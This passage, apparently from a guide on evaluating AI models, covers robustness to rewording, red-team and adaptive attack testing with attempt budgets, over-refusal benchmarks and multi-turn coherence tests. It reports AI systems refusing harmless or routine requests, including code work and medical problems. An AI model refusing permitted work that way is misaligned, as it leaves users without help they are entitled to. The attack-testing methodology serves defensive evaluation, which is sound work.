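Researchers who test agents make similar changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes tool faults, changes in the environment such as reordered fields or renamed parameters, and rewordings such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also separates rewordings from tool faults, but argues that they interact, so testing each only in isolation is incomplete. *AgentPerturb* (2026) applies three types of change to each of four parts of an agent's input: user messages, written procedures, context carried over from earlier, and tool specifications. Performance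 fell consistently across ten models, and it depended more on which part changed than on the type of change. A company with a limited budget should therefore spread its changes across the parts of the input before trying many variations of one part.

Some models do seem to ignore their input. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models multiple-choice questions with four options, each in six wordings. The six weakest models averaged 24%, about what guessing would achieve, and had almost identical scores on all six benchmarks. The most likely explanation is that each model always picked the same option, such as the first, which would make it perfectly consistent under rewording. Consistency correlated negatively with accuracy among models with up to 15 billion parameters (−0.51) and positively among larger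 models (0.79).

### CheckList

The best-known method for planning such tests is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted from software testing in *Beyond Accuracy*. The tester draws a grid with a row for each capability, such as vocabulary, negation, or handling the names of people and places. The columns are three types of test, and the tester tries to fill each cell that makes sense. Here are the failure rates from part of the grid for Google's 2019 commercial sentiment model, which judged whether a text was positive, negative or neutral.

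| Capability | Minimum-functionality test | Invariance test | Directional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names | 0.0% | 20.8% | not applicable |
| Negation | 76.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

A minimum-functionality test is a batch of simple items that all target one behaviour and have known answers. To test negation, for example, the tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each slot. A program generates every combination, including "I didn't love the food". Lists of 4, 5 and 10 entries would give 200 sentences.

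Ribeiro and colleagues ran the invariance test on names by swapping one place name for another in real tweets to airlines. A model failed if its label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. They ran the directional test on vocabulary by adding a phrase such as "You are lame" to the end of a tweet. A model failed if its sentiment score then rose by more than 0.1.

Neither of these tests needs an answer key, because the tester knows how the two responses should relate. The railway company could run both tests on thousands of real passenger messages without paying anyone to label the messages. But a model that is wrong in the same way both times still passes an invariance test, so the company also needs some items with known answers.

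The templates revealed failures that ordinary test data had hidden. A version of BERT was right on 91.5% of the sentences containing negation in a standard set of film reviews, but it failed on 84.8% of simple sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Three commercial models failed on at least 90% of them. Tagging existing items as "contains negation" would not have revealed these failures, probably because other words in a film review often give away its sentiment, so a model can do well without handling the negation.

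Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether the method helps people find bugs. Microsoft's sentiment team, which already tested its model extensively, spent about five hours with CheckList and found many bugs it had not known about. In a second study, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 serious bugs, those with the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 means little, but the list clearly helped. Although the models tested are now outdated, the grid works for any system that takes text.

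### Contrast sets

Templates produce simple sentences, but an evaluator may also want to know how a model handles small changes to realistic items. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that dataset builders slightly edit items from their own test sets, usually so that the correct answer changes. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

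The builders list the phenomena the dataset should test, then sample items and edit them by hand to target those phenomena. For a dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs, they changed "dogs" to "cats", or swapped one photograph for another, so that a true sentence became false. Most edits took one to three minutes, and at that rate 1,000 items would take roughly 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues advise against automating this step, because a program that could reliably make edits that change the answer would usually have to be capable of the task already. They also advise against watching a model's responses while editing, because the items would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

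Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading model of the time on each. Every model did worse on the edited items, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. They also measured contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. On the photograph dataset, accuracy was 76.4% on the original items and 61.1% on the edited ones, and consistency was 30.1%. For film reviews, the same three figures were 93.8%, 84.2% and 77.8%. The two consistency figures are not directly comparable, because the photograph sets had about three items each and the review sets had two.

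The clearest case came from a program that analyses grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs, because it nearly always attached the phrase to the same word in both.

Edited items might be harder than the originals or badly written. To check, members of the team answered at least 100 original and 100 edited items from each of four datasets, avoiding items they had written. Their scores were 0.4, 1.2, 3.0 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items, while the models' scores on those datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. The 6.8-point fall suggests that some edits in that dataset made the questions harder.

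### Four ways to count accuracy

When every question has several wordings, "accuracy" can mean at least four things, which *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines roughly as follows. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the system answers wording j of question i correctly and 0 otherwise, where j = 0 is the original wording. There are N questions, and question i has mᵢ wordings, including the original.

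- Original accuracy: (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ₀
- Average accuracy: (1/N) Σᵢ (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ cᵢⱼ
- Strict accuracy, which requires every wording to be right: (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ
- Any-wording accuracy, which requires at least one to be right: (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cᵢⱼ

Suppose the railway company asks four questions in three wordings each:

| Question | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
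| 1 | right | right | right | 3 |
| 2 | right | right | right | 3 |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | 2 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |

Original accuracy is 3/4, or 75%. Average accuracy is (3 + 3 + 2 + 0)/12, or 67%. The system answers only questions 1 and 2 correctly in every wording, so strict accuracy is 50%. It answers three questions correctly in at least one wording, so any-wording accuracy is 75%.

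Another assistant might answer exactly two wordings of each question correctly, including the original wording of three questions. Its original accuracy would also be 75% and its average accuracy 67%, but its strict accuracy would be 0% and its any-wording accuracy 100%. The first assistant reliably answers two of the questions correctly, while the second assistant's success on every question depends on how the passenger phrases it.

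Average accuracy estimates how often passengers will get a correct answer, provided that the test wordings resemble theirs. Strict accuracy matters more if two passengers with identical tickets must be told the same rule. Adding a wording can lower strict accuracy but never raise it, and the opposite is true of any-wording accuracy, so a report of either should state the number of wordings.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

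Faghih and colleagues applied these measures to 13 models, from the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-4.1. They randomly sampled 1,129 questions from SimpleQA and 511 from TruthfulQA, which test factual knowledge, and 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500, which test mathematics.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each prompt specified either a structural change, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or casual. The first of three filters removed any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the paraphrase and the original asked for exactly the same information. In the third, a separate model checked that each version implied the other. The tested models answered with random sampling turned off, so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

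Average accuracy usually stayed within 5 points of the original accuracy, and the largest change was 7.3 points. Individual answers changed much more. The team labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or, for the factual questions, not attempted. The label for the original wording differed from the most common label across the wordings on up to 23% of questions (the mismatch rate). Up to 47% of the sets of wordings produced at least two different labels. The table gives results for four of the models on TruthfulQA, in per cent.

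| Model | Original | Average | Strict | Any wording | Mismatch rate | Sets with conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 75.5 | 13.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 72.2 | 16.4 | 28.3 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.9 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 37.4 | 23.1 | 39.2 |

Qwen 3 1.7B's accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wordings and when the team took the most common answer across wordings. The label changed on 23.1% of the questions, but the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out.

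The maxima of 23% and 47% should be interpreted with care because they come from the smallest models and, on the factual datasets, include switches between a wrong answer and "I don't know". On SimpleQA, Qwen 3 1.7B had conflicting labels in 47% of sets but was right only about 1% of the time, so almost none of those conflicts involved a correct answer. Qwen 3 0.6B reached similar maxima on the mathematics datasets, which have only right and wrong answers. GPT-4.1 did much better on GSM8K, with a mismatch rate of 3.1% and conflicting answers in 15.1% of sets.

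Faghih and colleagues interpret any-wording accuracy as knowledge that a model has but does not always retrieve. They argue that a model is unlikely to guess an open-ended answer by chance. This argument is reasonable when the answer is a name or a date, but weaker when a question has few plausible answers, because each extra wording gives the model another try. The knowledge is also hard to use. When they had models write their own paraphrases before answering SimpleQA questions, GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Most of the change came from the model attempting questions that it had previously declined.

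### Whether rankings survive rewording

Lunardi and colleagues ran a larger test, with about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks and five paraphrases of each question. They made 1,000 random versions of each benchmark, picking one of the six wordings separately for each question, and compared the scores with those on the original wording. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original than on the typical random version, five scored about the same and one scored lower. The ranking of the models barely changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. If there are no ties, a τ above 0.9 means that fewer than one in 20 pairs of models swapped places.

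Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Brittlebench*. They made changes such as typing errors, extra spaces and added quotation marks, and a single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. But a ranking counts as altered if even one of the 15 pairs of models swaps order. The models that Lunardi and colleagues tested also ranged from 24% to 87% in accuracy, so most pairs were too far apart for a shift of a few points to reverse their order.

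A buyer who wants to rule out clearly weak models can therefore rely on the original wording. If the two best candidates are a point or two apart, the buyer should compare them on several wordings. The ranking also doesn't help a company that has promised a certain level of accuracy, because all the candidates may fall below that level.

### Whether the paraphrases keep the meaning

If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, the correct answer may change too, and a model may be marked wrong because of the writer's mistake. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports that two small models scored 6 to 10 points lower on paraphrased questions. The automatic checks mainly ensured that each paraphrase differed from the original and was not too short. Manual inspection then found that some paraphrases had added or dropped information,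 so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the models and how much to faulty paraphrases.

Faghih and colleagues checked more thoroughly. Five people judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic filters on 98.0% of those from TruthfulQA and 92.4% of those from GSM8K. GSM8K questions had about eight paraphrases each. If 7.6% of paraphrases are faulty and the faults fall at random, nearly half of all sets of eight contain at least one. A single faulty paraphrase can turn a strict success into a failure, but it lowers that question's average by only a ninth. At TruthfulQA's 2% error rate, about 15% of sets of eight would contain a fault, and not every fault would change the answer. Faulty paraphrases are therefore unlikely to explain the whole 18-point gap between GPT-4.1's original and strict accuracy on TruthfulQA.

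The team also repeated the GSM8K analysis with only those paraphrases that GPT-5 accepted as well. GPT-3.5's mismatch rate barely changed, from 12.7% to 12.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. The instability of GPT-3.5, the weaker model, is real, but bad paraphrases may have caused about half of the already small effect for the stronger GPT-4.1-mini.

Rigid scoring can create the same illusion. If the answer key contains "£10 fee", a simple program may mark "we deduct ten pounds" as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to such scoring. When a language model graded the answers by meaning, scores varied much less and rankings agreed more closely. This weakens older findings that relied on exact matching. It affects Faghih and colleagues less, because they had four language models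 grade each factual answer and accepted a label only if at least three agreed.

Some variation may not come from the wording, because many systems give different answers to an identical question. Romanou and colleagues ran each item once, so they treat their estimate of sensitivity to wording as an upper limit. The railway company can measure this other variation by repeating the original wording several times and checking whether the answers vary less than they do across paraphrases.

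### Results on newer models

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and several of the other models that Faghih and colleagues tested are older. Studies of newer models find smaller effects on some tasks and large ones on others.

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The largest drop from paraphrasing was 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5. The largest drop from changes to individual words, such as typing errors and split words, was 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look less robust than it can be. The team also points out that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by tidying up the language. A company that generates all its rewordings with a language model may therefore miss the untidy messages that models handle worst.

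Reasoning helped a great deal in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026). Its items describe a queue in scrambled order and ask whether one person is in front of another. The matched version rewords statements like "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy" and reshuffles them. GPT-5-mini, on a low reasoning setting, scored 70% on the original version and 72% on the matched one. Despite these similar scores, it got only one version right in 32.9% of pairs. It got both right in 54.6% and both wrong in 12.6%.

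GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 79.2% of the time without reasoning and 99.4% of the time with high reasoning effort, averaged over queues of 4 to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people and high effort, it scored 94% on the original version but only 65% on the matched one. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented these longest items, so length may not be the only cause of the gap. Still, a company should test rewordings at the reasoning setting it will use in service, on both its typical and its longest inputs.

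The wording of an instruction can affect whether a model follows it, even when a program can check the response exactly. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of a set length. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 (run without reasoning) and Claude Opus 4.8, complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Compliance also fell when a positive instruction put the number at the end of the sentence, from 54.9% to 36.7% in a comparison of nine models. With "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first place to fifth. People seldom phrase requests that way, so these results are better evidence about developers' instructions than about passengers' questions.

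In medicine, *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy, but it changed the systems' answers to between 8% and 23% of the questions.

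## Test cases for deliberate attacks

Typing errors and odd phrasings occur by chance, so the railway company can estimate from a sample of messages how often they cause mistakes. A passenger who wants a refund that the rules forbid chooses words deliberately and keeps whatever works. If one phrasing in a million gets the assistant to promise such a refund, it will hardly ever come up by accident, but an attacker needs to find it only once.

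Let h(a) be the probability that the assistant makes a forbidden promise in response to input a. Robustness to ordinary variation depends on the average of h over the messages that passengers normally send. Robustness to attack depends on the largest value of h over A, the set of all inputs that an attacker could produce. A list L of known attacks covers only part of A, so

average of h over L ≤ maximum of h over L ≤ maximum of h over A.

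Evaluators usually report the average over a fixed list of attacks, such as "3% of attacks succeeded". Apart from random variation between runs, the failure rate under the worst attack must be at least 3%, and it could be 100%. The score is therefore an upper bound on worst-case robustness, even when every attack on the list fails.

### Fixed lists and the defences that passed them

A fixed list takes few resources to run and gives every system the same items, which makes it useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. What it measures depends on how the evaluator uses it. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests. The original evaluation combined them with 16 attack methods, while Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends each request unchanged, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page. Both results are called HarmBench, but the leaderboard tests whether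 a model refuses an undisguised request, which is much easier than resisting an attack.

The same leaderboard tests 81 models on 995 prompts from conversations in which people attacked a language model, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* page. The original attackers could change course after reading a reply, but the saved prompts stay the same however a new model replies.

Research on image classifiers shows how misleading a fixed test can be. Researchers have spent over a decade proposing defences against attackers who make small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes three teams that broke many of these defences by designing attacks for each one. One team got past ten methods for detecting altered images. Another found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference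 had disrupted the usual attacks without making the classifier robust, and got past all seven. The third broke all 13 of the defences it examined from 2018 to 2020. Some defences have survived such tests, including adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images, though this lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones.

A fixed test with more varied attacks measures robustness more accurately, but it can still overstate it. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a re-evaluation of more than 50 defended image models with a standard mix of attacks. It lowered their measured robustness, often by more than 10 percentage points. Every model still faced the same mix, so even the lower scores were only upper bounds on robustness.

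*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap in language models. Defences with low failure rates on a fixed benchmark failed up to 50% of the time against attacks that adapted to them.

### Items written to fool one model

People can also write test items while a model responds to them. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this for a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A writer received a passage and one of those three labels, and tried to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After each try, the writer saw the probability the model gave each label. Other people then checked the statements that the model had misclassified.

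The team ran three rounds, with a stronger target each time. The first target was BERT, and the later ones were groups of newer RoBERTa models. Only statements that fooled the target and passed the human check went into the test sets. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a BERT model and a RoBERTa model trained on the same two older datasets.

| Model | Ordinary test | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
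|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

BERT's zero is there by construction, because the builders kept only items that it got wrong. RoBERTa leads by 47.6 points on those items, but trails BERT on both sets written against RoBERTa models. The RoBERTa model in the table wasn't one of the targets, which had learned from more data, but it seems to share their weaknesses. (Guessing would score about 33%.)

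*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a web platform and extended it to question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Across the four tasks, between 33% and 44% of the examples that people wrote caused a confirmed model error. These rates are specific to the target models and the people who attacked them. An evaluator who later gives the saved examples to a different model is using an ordinary fixed test set.

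Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting items on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. A new model can top the ranking by making different errors from the target model, even if it makes just as many, because the dataset has no items that would reveal them. Skills that the target model has mastered also drop out of the test. If the railway company kept only the questions that its present assistant gets wrong, and that assistant never makes a mistake about seat reservations, the new dataset would have no questions about reservations. A replacement that got every reservation question wrong could then look like an improvement.

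Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this concern by filtering four existing datasets. They removed the items that were easy for one model, the adversary, and repeated this with 18 different adversaries. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with a strong adversary. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, and models built on the same base as the adversary did especially badly. The filter also tended to keep items whose labels human annotators had disagreed about, so disputed answers had more influence on the comparison.

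Phang and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation for some of the instability, which is that a few items can reorder the models when all the scores fall between 35% and 45%. Their main experiments also concern automatic filtering. They found similar signs in two datasets that people had written to make models fail, but two datasets are too few for a firm conclusion, and Phang and colleagues don't rule the method out.

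Kiela and colleagues, writing in the same month as Bowman and Dahl, anticipated such objections. They accept that the items may be unnatural and may depend too much on the target model. They propose using several different models as targets, keeping the items from earlier rounds, and testing on ordinary data as well. They admit that nobody can allow for models that don't exist yet. They accept these risks because, they argue, the worst case matters more than the average in a critical system that deals with people.

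That is a good reason to attack the system that the company plans to use, but a weaker reason to rank systems on items that fooled a different system. Bowman and Dahl's criticism still applies to such rankings. They also suggest a comparison that is fairer because each system faces attacks aimed at it. In this competition, people try to fool each system and the organisers compare how difficult it was.

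### Attacking the system under test

In an adaptive search, a person or program attacks the system under test, reads each response and uses it to choose the next attempt. The railway company could hire five testers and allow each one 20 conversations of up to ten messages. An attack would succeed if the system promised a refund that the rules forbid, and somebody other than the tester would check each promise against the rules.

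If nobody succeeds, the company can report that five people with a stated level of skill tried 100 conversations without finding a weakness. The result is still an optimistic bound, because the testers covered only part of A. However, they could follow up on whatever looked promising.

Any system can look robust if testers put too little effort or skill into searching for attacks. Image researchers published a checklist in 2019 to guard against this, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises three of its points: adapting the attacks to the defence, using several different kinds, and confirming that the search has converged, meaning that further effort no longer improves it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) benchmarks the attacks themselves to find out which best reveal a model's weaknesses. The railway company could check its testers in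 a similar way by planting a known weakness in a copy of its assistant. If they miss it, their failure to find other weaknesses is little evidence that the assistant is robust.

Adaptive testing takes more resources than running a fixed list of attacks, and sometimes it isn't feasible. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used attackers who knew which defence they faced, but reports that one defence couldn't be tested this way within the budget. An evaluator in that position should write "not tested adaptively" instead of substituting a result from a fixed list.

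### Why the budget must accompany the score

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Two suppliers could therefore report failure rates of 1% and 63% for the same assistant if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 100.

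Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* states the number of attempts in the name of its metric, "chance of a break within one attempt". On its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, that chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. A reader can use these figures to compare the two models at one attempt, but not to tell how either would do against somebody who tries a hundred times.

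The formula can't supply the missing figure, because real attempts aren't independent. Attackers can learn from failed attempts, so a tenth attempt may well have a better chance than the first. The writers for Adversarial NLI, for example, saw the model's probabilities after each try and could tell when they were getting closer. Weaknesses can also be concentrated in a few inputs. Suppose testers try 100 different attacks once each and one succeeds. If that attack always works and the other 99 never do, success depends on which attack someone uses, not on how many times they repeat it. A passenger who finds the working attack can also post it online. The company, however, can block an account after several suspicious messages, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

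Measuring an attack's success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts is safer than measuring one of these rates and calculating the other two from it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) makes a similar case for image classifiers, where the limit on an attacker is usually how much they may alter the picture. If a test uses only one limit, a model can look robust when the attack merely failed.

Changing the limit on tries also changes the results. Writers for Adversarial NLI had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in the second. The average rose from 3.4 to 6.4 tries, which Nie and colleagues interpret as a sign that the rounds were getting harder. The second model probably was harder to fool, but the higher limit would have raised the average even if it wasn't.

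The railway company's claim has this kind of gap because it covers only attackers who send up to ten messages, while a passenger who fails can open a new conversation. The company should therefore state how many conversations each tester had and how long they were. It should also report the testers' skill, the time they spent and what they knew about the safeguards.

Results also depend on how testers access a model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of model safety, describes testing proprietary models through their developers' services and open-weight models without separate safety filters. This is sensible because anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the filters out, but the open-weight scores don't apply to a company that uses filters.

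### Harmless requests that look like attacks

An assistant that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a dataset made up entirely of attacks. The dataset therefore also needs harmless requests that resemble attacks, ideally in pairs that use the same message with different booking details. Suppose a passenger writes, "This is the third time I've asked. Just promise me the refund." The assistant must not promise a refund if the booking is for a Saver ticket, but it should agree to one, minus £10, if the booking is for a Flexible ticket. An assistant that refuses because of the passenger's tone will get the Flexible case wrong.

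Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. An early dataset, *XSTest* (2023), tested for it with safe questions such as how to blow up a balloon. The results suggested that models were reacting to particular words. The dataset had only 250 safe prompts, all written by hand, and within a year or so strong models could answer nearly all of them.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harmless prompts that sound suspicious. A language model with few restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and then rewrote each one as five requests that should be harmless but still sound suspicious. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. The resulting dataset has 80,000 harmless prompts, plus 600 harmful ones to detect models that answer everything. A subset, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, contains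 about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

Among 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.84 with different items and newer models. The Qwen 3.5 models it tested scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts.

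Models that resist attacks about equally well can still differ in how often they refuse harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports two ways of training a model to resist attacks, which were about equally successful on HarmBench. On the hard subset of harmless prompts, the original model refused 53%, one defended version refused 66%, and the other refused 99%. An evaluator who had only the attack results would have missed this difference.

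Those percentages don't estimate how often the models refuse ordinary users, because Cui and colleagues chose hard prompts that models had already refused. Bowman and Dahl's criticism applies here too, since the subset is harsher on the models used to select it. The selection can also concentrate labelling mistakes. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were really harmful, the vote would reduce that to 1.8% of the prompts that pass, or 16 in every 880. If models refused 90% of those 16 and 5% of the 864 harmless ones, about 14 harmful prompts and 43 harmless ones would go into a hard subset, and a quarter of its refusals would be correct. Somebody should read the selected prompts before treating every refusal as an error.

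Matched items make the comparison cleaner. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three biology research requests that describe the same kind of task but differ in how dangerous the subject is. The 19 models tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the requests. *RefusalBench* uses Youden's J to measure whether a model refuses the right ones. Here, J is the refusal rate on risky requests minus the rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.79, though it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. But even the riskiest requests could come from legitimate researchers, so people may disagree about whether a refusal is correct.

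Over-refusal also occurs in tests unrelated to safety. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate environments in text. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 41% of its items, including 374 of 526 about code but only 11 of 334 about games. Anthropic's evaluation of a different model, Claude Mythos 5.1, found that it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. The results don't conflict, since the models differ, but a set of sensitive-sounding questions probably wouldn't reveal that a model refuses routine work on code.

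In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 medical problems, while three other models refused none. Every refusal contained no text, which suggests that a safeguard blocked the request before the model began to answer. The railway company should therefore send its harmless requests that resemble attacks through the complete service, with the same filters and account limits that will apply to its passengers.

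## Multi-turn test cases for coherence

After its audit, the railway company had only nine test cases that could test whether an assistant uses a detail from earlier in the conversation. Before it writes more, the company has to decide which failures matter to it, because "coherence" covers at least four abilities, and a conversation that tests one may not test the others.

### Four kinds of coherence

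| What the assistant should do | Conversation that tests it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid contradicting itself | The assistant states that Saver tickets carry no refund. Four messages later, the passenger asks how much a Saver refund would be. | The last question in a new conversation |
| Keep to earlier requirements | The passenger asks for direct trains only, then discusses luggage, then asks for a train home. | The request for a train home with "direct trains only" beside it |
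| Combine information from several turns | The passenger mentions a bicycle, an off-peak ticket and a meeting at noon in separate messages, then asks which train to take. | The same question with all three details in one message |
| Recover from an early mistake | The assistant quotes an adult fare, and the passenger then mentions being 14. | The same conversation with a neutral reply in place of the quote |

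As in the company's coherence claim, the comparisons help rule out other causes of a failure, such as missing information about the refund rule. Like a test of rewording, a test for contradictions also needs cases in which the answer should change, such as when the passenger finds that the ticket is Flexible after all.

Two of the four tests depend on something the assistant wrote earlier. The company can write that earlier reply itself, so that every assistant starts from the same statement or mistake. But an assistant may respond differently to words it would never have written than to its own. Or the company can let each assistant write its own replies and keep the conversations in which it makes a mistake. Those mistakes are realistic, but each assistant then has to recover from different ones, and a careful assistant may produce only a few hard cases to score.

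### Conversations made of separate tasks

Many multi-turn benchmarks do little to test coherence. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) calls a conversation episodic if each turn sets a task that can be scored by itself. It puts most earlier multi-turn evaluations in this group, including work that built on MT-Bench, an early and popular benchmark. A later turn in an episodic conversation may refer back to an earlier one, for example by asking for a shorter version of the last reply, but the system doesn't have to combine details from several messages, as it does in a dependent conversation.

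The company's audit rule deletes the earlier messages to check whether a test case depends on them. "Make that shorter" would count as dependent under this rule, even though it may need only the previous message, so the company should also record how many earlier messages the answer draws on.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) points out another limitation of MT-Bench and its variants. Their user messages are written in advance, which makes the conversations shallow and unnatural. If the assistant asks which ticket the passenger has, the next user message can't be a reply to that question because it was already written.

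In an earlier version of their paper, Laban and Hayashi (2025) had two models translate ten-sentence German documents into English. The models received either the whole document at once or two more sentences in each message, with a request to translate everything so far. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, GPT-4o scored 35.9 with the whole document and 40.9 with two sentences at a time, and GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1. Neither model did worse over several turns, because each could translate the new sentences without reconsidering the old ones. An evaluator who tested only tasks like this would conclude that spreading a request over several messages does no harm.

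### Revealing an instruction piece by piece

Laban and colleagues built dependent conversations from 600 complete instructions in existing single-turn benchmarks. The instructions cover six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, describing tables and summarising documents.

In one of the mathematics problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. Melting costs him eight an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The split version has five pieces, which the user reveals one at a time:

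1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A system that answers after the fourth piece will probably say three hours, which is reasonable given the information it has. The fifth piece makes that answer wrong, so the system must replace it. The second piece doesn't affect the answer.

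A language model split each instruction into pieces and rewrote them as conversational messages. The first piece always states the overall goal, and the others have to make sense in any order. An automatic check then ran each instruction in its original form, as a list of pieces and as a shuffled list, ten times each. It rejected the instruction if either list scored below 80% of the original's score. Two of the researchers reviewed every instruction that passed. The manual work took about three hours per 100 instructions.

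The conversations need a user who can respond to what the assistant writes. Laban and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a user simulator, which is a language model that plays the user. It could see all the pieces and the conversation so far. In each message it revealed at most one piece, choosing the one that fitted best, such as one that answered the assistant's question. Whenever the assistant offered an answer, a program extracted and scored it. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or no pieces remained.

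They compared three conditions:

- In the full condition, the model receives the original instruction in one message.
- In the concatenated condition, it receives all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.
- In the split condition, it receives the pieces over several messages.

If P is the average score in a condition, the total loss divides into two parts:

P(full) − P(split) = [P(full) − P(concatenated)] + [P(concatenated) − P(split)].

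The first bracket is the drop in score from rewording the instruction, and the second is the drop from spreading the same words over a conversation. Here are the results for GPT-4.1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
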